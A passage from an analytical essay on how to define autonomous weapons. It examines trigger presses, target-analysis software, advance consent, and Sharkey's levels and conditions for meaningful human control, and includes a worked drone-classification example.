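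The crews of those air defences can stop the firing, but Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crews may not be able to do so in time to prevent the first wrong engagement.

The other reply is to deny that a launch is a trigger press. For the crew, the button that launches a Harpy may be no different from the button that fires a HARM, and in both cases pressing it is the last thing anyone does before the explosion. The reply therefore works only if "trigger press" means a press that comes after somebody or something has picked out the target. That restriction is fair, but anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that a weapon lacks autonomy simply because a person fires it.

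### Consenting in advance

American policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon time its own shots, and Scharre and Horowitz report that some precise weapons already do. With one kind of electronic rifle sight, the shooter marks a target and holds the trigger back, and the rifle fires only when the sight's computer calculates that the shot will hit.

The rifle's computer performs the last step before the bullet leaves, which the trigger argument treats as decisive, yet hardly anyone would call the rifle an autonomous weapon. The shooter found the target, can still see it and can let go of the trigger if a child runs into view. The computer controls only the moment of firing. The rifle falls outside the UN characterisation because the shooter has determined the specific target. Under the American directive it is semi-autonomous, if the directive applies at all. The directive excludes unguided munitions,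 but if that exclusion covered the rifle, it would also seem to cover ship-defence guns that select their own targets and fire unguided rounds, which would be odd.

The rifle sight therefore counts against the trigger argument, as the Harpy does. The Harpy is autonomous even though a human act starts the attack, while a rifle with the sight isn't autonomous even though a machine performs the final act.

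It is less clear how far advance consent can extend. If a shooter marks one hovering drone and the rifle fires a second later, the shooter has chosen the target, with a short delay. If a guard instead holds down a switch that lets a gun fire at any drone entering a sector during the next hour, the guard has consented to a class of targets, as the people who launch a Harpy do. The weapon's task becomes a search when the consent no longer refers to a particular target. A longer delay doesn't by itself have this effect, since a shooter could wait an hour for a clear shot at a particular sniper.

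A description of a weapon's hardware may not reveal much about what a trigger press decides. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a new American turret, in July 2026. It detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Winter offers it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in the field, but a semi-autonomous weapon can also detect, track and aim, and Winter does not say who or what fires the gun. The turret could plausibly work in three ways. If a marine picks a drone and the turret times the burst, it resembles the rifle sight. If the turret proposes the drone and the marine agrees, the marine is approving a target. If the marine switches it on and watches, it is what the US calls an operator-supervised autonomous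 weapon.

### The mine, which nobody fires

No one presses a trigger when a mine explodes. The people who lay it choose where it goes and what will set it off, perhaps a certain weight or the magnetic field of a hull, and the victim later triggers it. If the lack of a trigger press were enough to make a weapon autonomous, the mine, a very old weapon, would be the most autonomous of all.

Few people talk about mines in that way. Scharre and Horowitz call them "automatic", a word for simple mechanical responses, and argue that human control over a mine takes a different form. The person who laid it doesn't know which ship will set it off but knows where, because the mine can't move. They make an exception for mines that release a torpedo, such as the PMK-2, which Russia and China had in service in 2015. Because these can chase a ship, Scharre and Horowitz consider them more like the Harpy than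 an ordinary mine.

The American directive's exclusion of mines is about which policy applies to them and isn't evidence of how they work. Gubrud would also leave landmines out of a new treaty, for the practical reason that other treaties already cover them. Under the UN characterisation, whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a fuse that reacts to weight "identifies" and "selects" anything. A pressure plate does both if matching a signal to any preset value is enough, but neither if identification requires telling one kind of object from another, since it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

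### Approving a target the machine found

Harder cases arise when the machine finds a target and then waits for a person to press the trigger. South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, developed in the 2000s by Samsung Techwin and others. Cameras watch a stretch of ground, software detects and follows anyone who enters it, and the system can demand a password by loudspeaker. People chose the place and adopted the rule that anyone there is presumed hostile. The software then draws attention to a particular person and keeps the gun aimed at them.

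Accounts differ on whether the gun can then fire by itself. Some sources describe an automatic mode in which it can, while a soldier supervises, and Saxon counts the South Korean sentries among weapons already able to respond with lethal force. A company spokesman denied in 2010 that the robots could fire automatically. Scharre and Horowitz report both versions without choosing between them, and the public evidence doesn't really settle which is correct.

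Under American policy, a sentry gun that fired at people on its own would have to go through the senior review, because the exemption for base defences doesn't cover weapons that target people. If a guard had to accept a prompt before the gun fired, it could avoid the review as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though everything up to the prompt would be the same.

The best argument that the guard who accepts the prompt is selecting the target comes from air combat. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot firing at an aircraft too far away to see, which a computer has identified mostly from radar. The pilot has no image of the aircraft but knows its height and speed, its response to a signal that tells friend from foe, and something of what is happening in the area. The pilot uses this information to decide whether to attack. Although the machine found the aircraft, it seems right to say that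 the pilot selected it. Crews at air-defence consoles can be in the same position when they keep the system out of its automatic mode and approve each launch. If every proposal by a machine made the weapon autonomous, much of ordinary air warfare would have been autonomous for decades.

The case against is clearer at the border. The guard sees an outlined figure on a screen and has a button to fire the gun. Everything the guard knows about the figure comes from the gun's cameras, and the screen shows no other target. One can say that the guard decides whether the gun fires while the machine decides at whom. One can also say that the guard decides whom to shoot by deciding whether to shoot this person, since no one else is in question. The dispute persists because both descriptions are accurate.

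The official definitions don't settle whether pressing the trigger counts as selecting the target. In 2012 the American directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". That wording supports counting the press as selection, because until the press nobody has determined that the gun will fire. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement", which sounds closer to what the software does. The change may not reflect any change in policy, but it weakens the textual case for treating approval as selection.

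The American categories also leave a gap here. A gun that cannot fire without approval is not autonomous, because it needs further intervention after activation. But it is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the target, with "operator control" over that decision. If a guard accepts every prompt without looking, it is hard to see how the guard has that control, and in practice the gun fits neither definition. The directive avoids this problem by classifying weapons by how officials *intend* people to use them, so a guard's inattention does not change the gun's category.

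Under the UN wording, a state could similarly say that its guard "determined" the target at the very end by accepting the prompt. Sub-paragraph 1A does not rule this out, because it deals with human work done in advance. The chair's team added it to meet the concern that restoring the verb "identify" would narrow the category, according to the *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks.

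This point may come to matter legally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons, though its content and legal status remain unsettled. If obligations ever depend on the UN characterisation, adding a button will be an easy way to avoid them.

### Where the argument goes wrong

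The problem with the trigger argument is that "intervention" is ambiguous. If it means any human act without which the attack would not happen, then every trigger press is an intervention, but the first premise is false because the Harpy is autonomous even though a human act starts it. If it means an act that determines what the weapon will attack, the first premise comes much closer to the official definitions, but the second premise is true of only some trigger presses.

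A defender can adopt a narrower meaning, an act that must come after the machine has found its target and before it applies force. The argument then applies to the sentry gun in its approval mode but not to the Harpy. I think this is about right as a reading of the present texts, at least where they join the functions with "and". A weapon that can't complete an attack until somebody approves the target is not, as a whole, an autonomous weapon system.

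 It remains possible that the machine did nearly all the work of choosing, and the narrower argument has no bearing on that.

### Gubrud's attack on "semi-autonomous"

Gubrud objects that the American policy treats this narrow result as if it settled much more. Because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, he writes, they get "a green light" for development and use. Yet such a weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the operator's selection of targets, which the directive hardly explains. Gubrud asks whether selection means a commander making a decision, an operator giving commands, or a system reporting that it has found some targets and "getting a 'Go'".

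His main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was entering production when he wrote, with deployment planned for 2018. In a video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies which of several ships it will attack and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

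The official position is that an operator has selected the target, and Scharre and Horowitz defend it most fully. Scharre was a principal author of the 2012 directive, though their paper is not government policy. They suggest defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". On this view, a missile that uses recognition software to find the ship an officer chose is a more accurate version of the Wren torpedo. They also prefer not to say that the weapon makes a "decision", to avoid questions about machine intelligence and free will.

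Gubrud replies that machines do make decisions in the ordinary engineering sense. The missile approaches an unknown ship, computes a score for how well the ship matches its intended target, and attacks if the score is high enough. Nobody can set the threshold at complete certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. He adds that if a human nominating the target is enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, the Terminator might qualify.

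The official reply is convincing for weapons like the HARM, whose flight is so short that the crew must have a particular target in mind. It is weaker for a missile that can search. An officer may have named one ship, but over a long flight the software has more opportunities to mistake another ship for it. A particular flotilla also counts as a specific target group, so a missile could still be classed as semi-autonomous if a person selected only the flotilla and the missile selected the ship.

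Gubrud has another concern about weapons that need only a "Go" signal, which he calls "nearly autonomous": an engineer could easily remove the need for the signal. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of any existing weapon that a modification makes autonomous. The department must also document its grounds for treating a weapon as exempt. These rules bind only the American military, and they don't make the modification any harder to carry out in a war.

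Gubrud concedes a lot to the trigger argument. His test, which he calls "autonomy without mystery", is that a system is autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. By that test, a sentry gun waiting for approval is not yet autonomous, while a homing missile is autonomous as soon as it leaves the aircraft, even if the pilot chose its target carefully. Scharre and Horowitz object that autonomous weapons would then be some seventy years old and the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud agrees that they are that old and proposes to list the older weapons that a treaty should permit.

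His test is clearer than the official one, but it tracks whether a human can still step in and reveals little about who chose the target. Scharre and Horowitz suggest the terms "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons, which address that choice directly. The HARM is human-targeted and the Harpy is self-targeted. The sentry gun with its prompt fits neither term very well, because the software picked out the figure and the guard agreed.

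## Whether analysing targets is autonomy of the weapon's own

When a sentry gun outlines a figure on a screen and a guard agrees to fire, the trigger argument considers only what the guard did. A rival argument starts from what the software did beforehand:

1. Choosing a target means narrowing many candidates to one.
2. The program does part of the narrowing without a person considering each candidate.
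3. A machine that performs a function without human intervention is autonomous in that function.
4. So the weapon exercises autonomy of its own, even if a person fires it.

Few people make this argument in exactly these steps, but Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, comes close in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015). Roff treats a weapon's functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) as options that designers can choose from. In Roff's account, South Korea's sentry gun has an "autonomous" targeting function but cannot move or fire by itself. Many guided bombs, by contrast, steer and detonate themselves, but people choose the target.

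In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that the ethical difficulty lies in the machine's "'selection–decision' backend operations", even with a human somewhere on the loop. Schwarz's examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The software searches the sensor data and lists "objects of interest". It doesn't determine whether any of them is hostile, and a person fires. An Army engineer compared it to "an extra soldier in the tank". The comparison supports Schwarz's case, because an extra soldier would be choosing what to point out.

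The first premise is Sari's account of selection as repeated narrowing. The third is the functional sense of autonomy, which comes from Scharre and Horowitz. They define autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input", a definition Cook quotes in *Taming Killer Robots*, though Scharre and Horowitz prefer not to say that a weapon decides anything.

The second premise is a factual claim that is true of only some weapons. It is false if the operator watches the whole video with the software's marks laid over it and has time to look at each vehicle, because the software then only draws attention to some of them. It is true if the screen leaves out the vehicles the software didn't pick, or if there are too many vehicles for the operator to look at each one.

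### The "merely programmed" objection

An obvious objection is that nothing in the program belongs to the machine, because a person decided what a launcher looks like and the drone only applies that decision. Tim McFarland, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and the law, makes the best case for this in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an ICRC blog post that does not state the organisation's own position. He argues that human-written software determines everything such a weapon does, short of a malfunction, so autonomous control is itself "an exercise of human control". In his view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon still relies on human decisions, but people make them earlier, when they define the process the machine carries out, instead of live during the attack.

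McFarland was writing about weapons that can fire by themselves, so if the objection works, it applies to the Harpy as much as to a drone that waits for its operator. No weapon would then be autonomous in the sense at issue. Under the UN text, by contrast, human programming does not exclude a system from the characterisation. But McFarland doesn't really deny the third premise. McFarland grants in the post that saying a weapon selects targets is "correct on a strictly technical level", but objects that it can mislead in a discussion about control. People may well control a weapon through its software while the software sorts the vehicles without help.

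Scharre makes this point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which "is not self-aware, but it plays chess on its own", in remarks from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank. IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, wrote the rules by which Deep Blue scored positions. They didn't choose its moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and probably none of them could have found moves good enough to win. *Meaningful human command* (2023) says more generally that programming and surroundings influence and may restrict an autonomous agent, human or artificial, but that within those limits it can determine its own actions for a time.

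Even a very simple rule can produce results that its author did not choose. In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes distinguishes a weapon's target profile from the set of things its users intend to hit. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, which includes children and sheep as well as soldiers. The designer chose the 10-kilogram threshold without choosing any of the victims, though this doesn't make the mine autonomous.

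### Written rules and learned classifiers

The objection is strongest when a person wrote the criteria, as with the Harpy's library. An engineer can enter the signature of a hostile radar, and a colleague can later read the entry, see why a signal matched it, and correct it.

A learned classifier gets its criteria from labelled examples, without anyone writing a rule about tubes or wheels. People collect images and label each one "launcher" or "not a launcher". A program with very many adjustable values predicts a label for each image. A training procedure measures the error, adjusts the values slightly to reduce it, and repeats this until the predictions are good enough. The criteria are in the final values, but engineers can print out every value and still not know which features of a vehicle the classifier responds to. If most of the launcher photographs came from a desert, the classifier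 may have learned partly to recognise sand.

*Stop Saying “AI”* describes a shift in military decision support from hand-crafted rules towards training on data. It also discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. That amounts to a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and the paper raises the question of whether this is enough. The variety of the frames surely matters more than their running time. The important point for the question of autonomy is that people gave the missile examples of targets rather than a definition of one.

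Those people still chose and labelled the images, decided what would count as an error and set the threshold for a match. Roff asks whether a weapon could be semi-autonomous merely because a human had preselected its training data. Roff thinks the common-sense answer is no but that militaries may say yes. The American directive did not then define "operator", so Roff wondered whether the programmer was one. The 2023 version, as Sari notes, defines an operator as someone who "operates a platform or weapon system", which seems to exclude the programmer.

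Schwarz puts more emphasis on learning. With a neural network such as AlphaGo, which beat leading players at Go, engineers can specify the outcome they want but cannot control, or necessarily understand, how the program reaches it. This is a good reason to doubt that the criteria are the programmer's, but a weaker reason to call the machine autonomous. A roulette wheel is also unpredictable without being autonomous, and Deep Blue played chess on its own using rules that its engineers could read. Learned classifiers therefore weaken the objection that the machine is "merely programmed", but the argument from target analysis does not depend on them.

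A weapon that went on learning after launch would raise a harder problem than one whose classifier stays fixed after training, which developers can test. Sari warns that if the weapon adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds in the field, it would be hard to say whether it was applying a human's legal judgement or making a new one. When a reader of the ICRC post raised a similar worry, the reply was that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn, but it left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Moyes would prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force.

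### Filters, scouts and spreadsheets

Another objection is that the argument applies too widely, because armies have always relied on someone or something to narrow down what might be a target. A radar discards echoes from hills and rain before they reach the screen, and a scout sees forty vehicles and reports three. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in defining AI in *Meaningful Human Command*. They write that software that only displays a picture of the battlefield may influence a commander's decision, but so may "every piece of information assessed by a human". According to *Stop Saying “AI”*, Israel has played down one of its programs for proposing targets by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

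The scout is the easier case because the third premise covers only what a machine does without human intervention. Here a person does the narrowing, and the commander can ask the scout what the other thirty-seven vehicles were.

The radar filter does satisfy the premises, so it is better to accept that the radar is autonomous in discarding echoes. This sounds alarming only if one assumes that "autonomous" means dangerous. In a 2021 study for CNAS, Work writes without alarm that the American military has used weapons "with autonomous functionalities" for eight decades.

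The drawback of accepting this is that, if even a rain filter has some autonomy, knowing that a weapon has some does not show whether anyone should worry about it. It is more useful to ask what the machine sorts by. A rain filter removes things that nobody would think of attacking. The drone's classifier sorts vehicles by the property that makes them targets, so its mistakes are mistakes about whom to attack or spare. A spreadsheet can do either kind of sorting. Sorting names by date of birth is clerical, but sorting them by a computed score for how likely each person is to be a fighter is part of choosing targets.

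The boundary is not sharp. If a radar ignores slow objects to keep birds off the screen, it will also ignore a slow drone.

### Advice the operator can refuse

Someone could still argue that the software only advises, because "select" has a narrower sense, which Sari finds in a provision of the law of targeting about choosing between military objectives. In this sense, identifying a target produces information about it, while selecting it commits somebody to a course of action. The International Criminal Court has similarly grouped selection with "deciding on the attack". The drone's software would then identify launchers and the operator would select one. Roff has complained that the American definition leaves this unclear, asking in a Future of Life Institute article, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

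Other writers, and the directive itself, use the word more freely:

- *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes weapons with a human in the loop as ones that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command".
- Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) include, in their scale of human control, a level at which a program selects the targets and a human must approve them.
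- The American directive's statement of its scope, which CNAS (2023) reproduces, mentions guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

People evidently find it natural to say that a machine selects targets even when a human makes the final decision, though this usage can't settle whether analysing targets counts as autonomy of the weapon's own.

Whether the system's output is really advice depends on what grounds the operator has for refusing it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the hypothetical case of a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian but seems to be making a hostile approach, in a war in which the enemy has faked such signals before. The system has the data behind the identification, but the operator does not, and there is little time. The operator is free to refuse but has hardly anything to judge by except the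 system's own report.

The United States has conceded something similar. In a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, it said that an operator who had meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon, but only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended, "would be exercising little, if any, judgment". How often automation bias leads people to behave like this is a question for experiments.

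An operator with time and independent evidence can treat each mark on the screen as advice and refuse it. But the operator gets no advice about the vehicles that the software leaves unmarked, so the software alone sets those candidates aside, which is also part of selecting targets.

### A worked example

In a fictional example, a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 40 are rocket launchers. Its software flags 60 vehicles, 36 of them launchers and 24 of them other vehicles. The software finds 90 percent of the launchers and classifies 972 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Yet two in five of its flags are wrong, because the other vehicles it could mistake for launchers far outnumber the launchers.

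One operator approves every flag. A second operator examines each one, catches three quarters of the false flags and never rejects a real launcher.

| | Approves every flag | Catches three quarters of the false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles attacked | 60 | 42 |
| Launchers among them | 36 | 36 |
| Other vehicles among them | 24 | 6 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 40% | 14% |
| Vehicles that no person considers | 940 | 940 |
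| Launchers among those | 4 | 4 |

The second operator spared 18 vehicles and the people in them, so this operator's approval was not a formality. The first operator had to press the trigger for each attack, but the drone would have attacked the same 60 vehicles if a wire had connected the software directly to the trigger.

Even the second, more careful operator's good result depends heavily on the software. If the 60 vehicles were picked at random instead, they would include only 2.4 launchers on average. The first operator would attack all 60, nearly all of them wrongly. The second operator, still catching three quarters of the false flags, would attack about 17 vehicles, about 14 of them wrongly.

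*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) allows a more precise answer by distinguishing the machine's classification (Y), the human's action (X) and the outcome (Z). One can then measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the classification is known. Information theory usually measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, so the share that remains is H(Z|Y) divided by H(Z). For the first operator this share is zero, because the flags predict every attack. For the second it is about 0.053 bits out of 0.251, or 21 percent. By this measure the software accounts for the other 79 percent.

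Such percentages need careful handling because the measure counts every vehicle the software correctly ignores towards the software's share, however easy the decision was. If the drone had filmed 9,000 more tractors and other vehicles, and the software had correctly ignored them all, the second operator's share would fall to about 13 percent, although the operator's work would be the same.

Whoever set the software's threshold also affected the share of wrong attacks. Suppose they had set it higher, so that the software flagged only 30 launchers and 5 other vehicles. The operator who approves everything would then attack all 35 and be wrong about 5, again 14 percent. The drone would miss six more launchers, but the person who set the threshold, perhaps months earlier, would have reduced the share of wrong attacks as much as the second operator's careful checking did.

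### Autonomy in a function and an autonomous weapon

The argument supports only the conclusion that the drone is autonomous in sorting vehicles. Concluding that the drone as a whole is an autonomous weapon would require a further premise connecting this one function to the whole weapon.

The simplest such premise is that autonomy in any one critical function is enough to make a weapon autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition has this effect. The premise is clear, but under it ordinary homing missiles also count as autonomous, which is the usual objection to definitions that join the critical functions with "or".

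One could instead say that nominal approval does not count as human intervention. That fits the case of the operator who approves every flag, but it also means that the same drone would be an autonomous weapon during one operator's shift and not during the next. This standard might be acceptable for describing a particular attack, but officials who must classify a drone before it is used could not apply it.

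Schwarz argues that any analysis should include systems that can act autonomously in their critical functions, even if designers have kept a human in the targeting loop. Gubrud has much the same concern about weapons that need only a "Go". If a change of setting would let the drone fire by itself at the targets it has matched, that is a good reason to treat it as an autonomous weapon. But the reason is that it could fire by itself, which depends only partly on its ability to analyse targets. A headquarters program that ranks targets can't fire at anything, however much it narrows the choice.

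The modest conclusion matters even without the strong one. SIPRI (2025) recommended that policy on decision-support systems build on what states have learned about autonomous weapons, especially about human oversight, legal compliance and accountability. It also found that decision support raises issues of its own. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that people can offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets" onto programs that propose targets, and that this problem may be worse with such programs than with weapons that attack on their own. This is a reason to regulate these programs, whether or not anyone calls them weapons.

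### The orders that came first

A defender of human control can accept all this about the software and still point out that humans in a chain of command always act before it does. Somebody ordered the mission, chose the area and decided that launchers were worth attacking. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations a state may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that it follows steps like those in NATO doctrine and that humans still make "the critical decisions about when and how to employ the system".

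These earlier decisions can be extensive. If a weapon like the SPICE-250 searches an area for several classes of target, people set the classes, the profiles and the threshold for a match. Sari notes that they also set which targets the weapon should prioritise if it finds more than one. The weapon then ranks the objects that qualify and divides the attack among them.

The reply is correct that people start every such attack. It doesn't refute the modest conclusion, though, because an order can leave choices open, and armies rely on this. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command, NATO's official approach, in which commanders state their intent and the limits of an operation and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A lieutenant told to stop an enemy advance may choose which of two bridges to hold, and nobody would say that the general's order had already made that choice.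 An order to destroy the launchers in a valley likewise settles the class and the place, but the software still picks the 60 vehicles, including the 24 that are not launchers. (The comparison has a limit: the lieutenant can answer for the choice, and the drone can't.)

Earlier decisions are also incomplete in law. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular person or object to be attacked and continues until the attack begins. According to the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, even putting a specific target on an approved list doesn't discharge the duty, and staff must keep reassessing the target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, appeal judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

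## Sharkey on how machine autonomy restricts or expands human deliberation

People have a duty to keep checking a target until the attack begins, and they can carry it out only with the time and information they have. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, made this the centre of his work on weapons. He also chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on such weapons. In *Losing control of our humanity*, Sharkey and Brehm (2014) pointed out that a government promising "human control" might mean only that a person presses a button to start an attack, or even just programs a weapon for a mission. They wanted governments to show that the person in control was engaged, meaning that the person knew what was in the target area, thought about it and could stop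 the attack.

This shifts the question from whether a person acts to what that person can know and think when acting. An operator who presses the button after ten minutes of study performs the same act as one who presses it after two seconds. DiNapoli (2026) makes a similar point about American policy in *The End of the Loop*, urging the Pentagon to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. DiNapoli argues that what matters is how and to what extent people keep control of a process.

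### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey's view is based on a distinction between two types of human reasoning, which the 2018 paper *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Automatic reasoning (Kahneman's System 1) is fast and handles routine or practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis. Deliberative reasoning (System 2) is slow and handles matters like a diplomatic decision. It needs attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it if they have attention to spare.

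Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that matter when someone judges a target. One is that it neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt, so a person who sees something that might be a legitimate target immediately accepts it as one and doesn't look for other explanations. Another is that it invents causes and intentions by linking fragments of information into a story. For example, someone who sees people loading muckrakes, a farm tool, onto a truck might conclude that they are loading rifles.

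Automatic reasoning is also biased to believe and confirm. If a computer suggests a target, an operator relying on automatic reasoning alone will very probably accept it, and people tend to pick out evidence that fits what they already believe. Finally, an operator reasoning automatically uses the evidence at hand and ignores what is missing. A man firing a rifle may look hostile, but a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

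The two farm examples call for different remedies. An operator who thinks longer about the truck may realise that the long objects could be tools. But an operator who sees only a narrow picture of a man with a rifle can't discover a wolf outside the frame by thinking longer, so somebody has to move the camera. Good judgement therefore requires situational awareness as well as deliberation, and a machine can affect either.

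### The five levels

Sharkey uses this psychology to judge five levels of human control, numbered from the most human control to the least.

At level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal, a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack. The commander or operator must fully understand the situation in the target area, be able to notice and respond to changes since planning, and have time to think about what the target is and whom the attack might harm. There must also be a quick way to suspend or cancel the attack.

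At level 2, a program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack. This could be acceptable, provided the human actually deliberates and considers whether *any* of the suggestions is a lawful target. Sharkey is particularly worried about ranked lists, because a hurried or distracted operator will tend to accept the top suggestion.

At level 3, the program selects one target and a human must approve it before the attack. Sharkey rejects this level because operators come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it. He bases this on Mary Cummings's experiment with an interface for supervising missiles.

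At level 4, the program selects a target and the human has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey rejects this too, because time pressure brings out all four weaknesses. He cites the Patriot air-defence system's attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq as an example. He also objects that a veto makes attack the default, whereas the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt.

At level 5, the program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement. Sharkey considers this unacceptable because the weapon is then autonomous in its critical functions.

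A person fires or approves the attack at each of the first three levels, yet Sharkey rejects level 3, so a trigger press alone does not make control adequate in his scheme. The drone that marks rocket launchers would be at level 2 if it showed its operator several marked vehicles and at level 3 if it showed only the best match, though the operator would press the same button in both cases.

Sharkey's position on level 3 has changed over time. He and Brehm rejected it in February 2014. A month later he spoke at an expert meeting in Geneva, and his summary in the meeting's report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), says that level 3 "could be acceptable given the adequate time for deliberation". By 2018 he again considered it unacceptable and no longer mentioned the exception.

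The exception fits Sharkey's reasons better than the flat rejection does. An operator at level 3 with one proposed target, half an hour and a second camera can deliberate better than an operator at level 2 with a ranked list of eight targets and ten seconds. In Sharkey's defence, an inspector can tell from a weapon's design whether it proposes one target or several, but not whether future operators will have enough time. Having to choose among several targets may also make an operator think, though much less so if the software has already ranked them.

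### The five conditions

The guidelines end with five conditions that Sharkey considers necessary for meaningful human control. The person in charge of an attack should:

1. fully understand the target area and its context at the moment of launching that attack;
2. be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
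4. have enough time to deliberate about the nature of the targets, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow;
5. have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

Sharkey takes the five conditions almost word for word from the description of level 1. Level 2 is therefore acceptable only to the extent that a person choosing from a list of targets can meet them. Pressing the trigger is not one of the conditions, and it does not satisfy any of them by itself.

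The conditions are also more precise than the levels because they separate requirements that can fail independently. An operator might have plenty of time but know little about what is happening in the area, or know the situation very well but have no way to stop the missile after launch.

### Where the scale came from

Sharkey adapted the scale from research on supervisory control, which studies how people oversee machines that do part of a job. A well-known scale from that field is the ten-step list that T. B. Sheridan and colleagues published in 1983, which Saxon reproduces. Sharkey's guidelines credit the field in general and do not name Sheridan, but the two scales match closely:

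| Sharkey's level | Nearest steps in Sheridan's list | Sharkey's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before any attack | 1: the computer offers no help | The ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses | 2 and 3: the computer offers every alternative, or a shorter list | Acceptable if the human deliberates |
| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve | 4 and 5: the computer offers one option and carries it out if the human approves | Unacceptable |
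| 4. A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | 6: the human can veto before the computer acts | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks | 7 to 10: the computer acts, and informs the human always, on request, when it decides to, or never | Unacceptable |

Sharkey passes judgement on each level, while Sheridan's list only describes who does what. Sharkey also treats Sheridan's last four steps as one, which makes sense for weapons because a report after the explosion comes too late to save anyone.

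A less obvious difference is that Sheridan's first step requires only that a computer give no help, whereas Sharkey's level 1 requires that a human deliberate. A soldier who fires a rifle by reflex is at Sheridan's first step but not at Sharkey's level 1, and doesn't fit Sharkey's other levels either, since no program is involved. Conversely, an officer who studies a ship for an hour using radar and a computer might well be at level 1.

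Sheridan distinguishes a computer that shows every alternative from one that shows only some of them, but Sharkey's level 2 covers both. In the drone example, an operator whose screen showed only the 60 marked vehicles could not see that a marked "launcher" was part of a convoy of similar lorries. Sharkey says that people are bad at noticing when evidence is missing, so the scale should include this distinction.

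Both scales also assume one person and one machine. Saxon points out that one operator may now watch several weapons, and a single weapon may have several subsystems with different degrees of autonomy. An operator could have enough time to consider one proposed target but not six that arrive together.

### How a machine can restrict or expand deliberation

Sharkey's levels and his account of reasoning together imply that a machine's autonomy can either restrict or expand a person's deliberation and situational awareness. The guidelines mostly describe the first effect. The second is implicit in his hope of combining the strengths of people and computers. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, argues that the right balance between the two would have a greater humanitarian effect than letting programs control the weapons. In his 2014 summary he gave computers the tasks of searching large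 sets of data, responding quickly and doing many routine things at once, and gave people deliberation and judgement. (He also counted perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively as human strengths. Computers have since become much better at both.)

The restricting effects follow from the four weaknesses. A person under a time limit can use only automatic reasoning, and a person given a ranked list sees an answer before looking for one. Missing context is harder to notice. Saxon describes SoSITE, a 2015 US research programme in which a pilot would command a group of uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft would send the pilot only limited information before the decision to attack, and software would plan the attack and program the weapons "with minimal pilot burden". The pilot would still decide whether to attack, but would have little information on which to base the decision.

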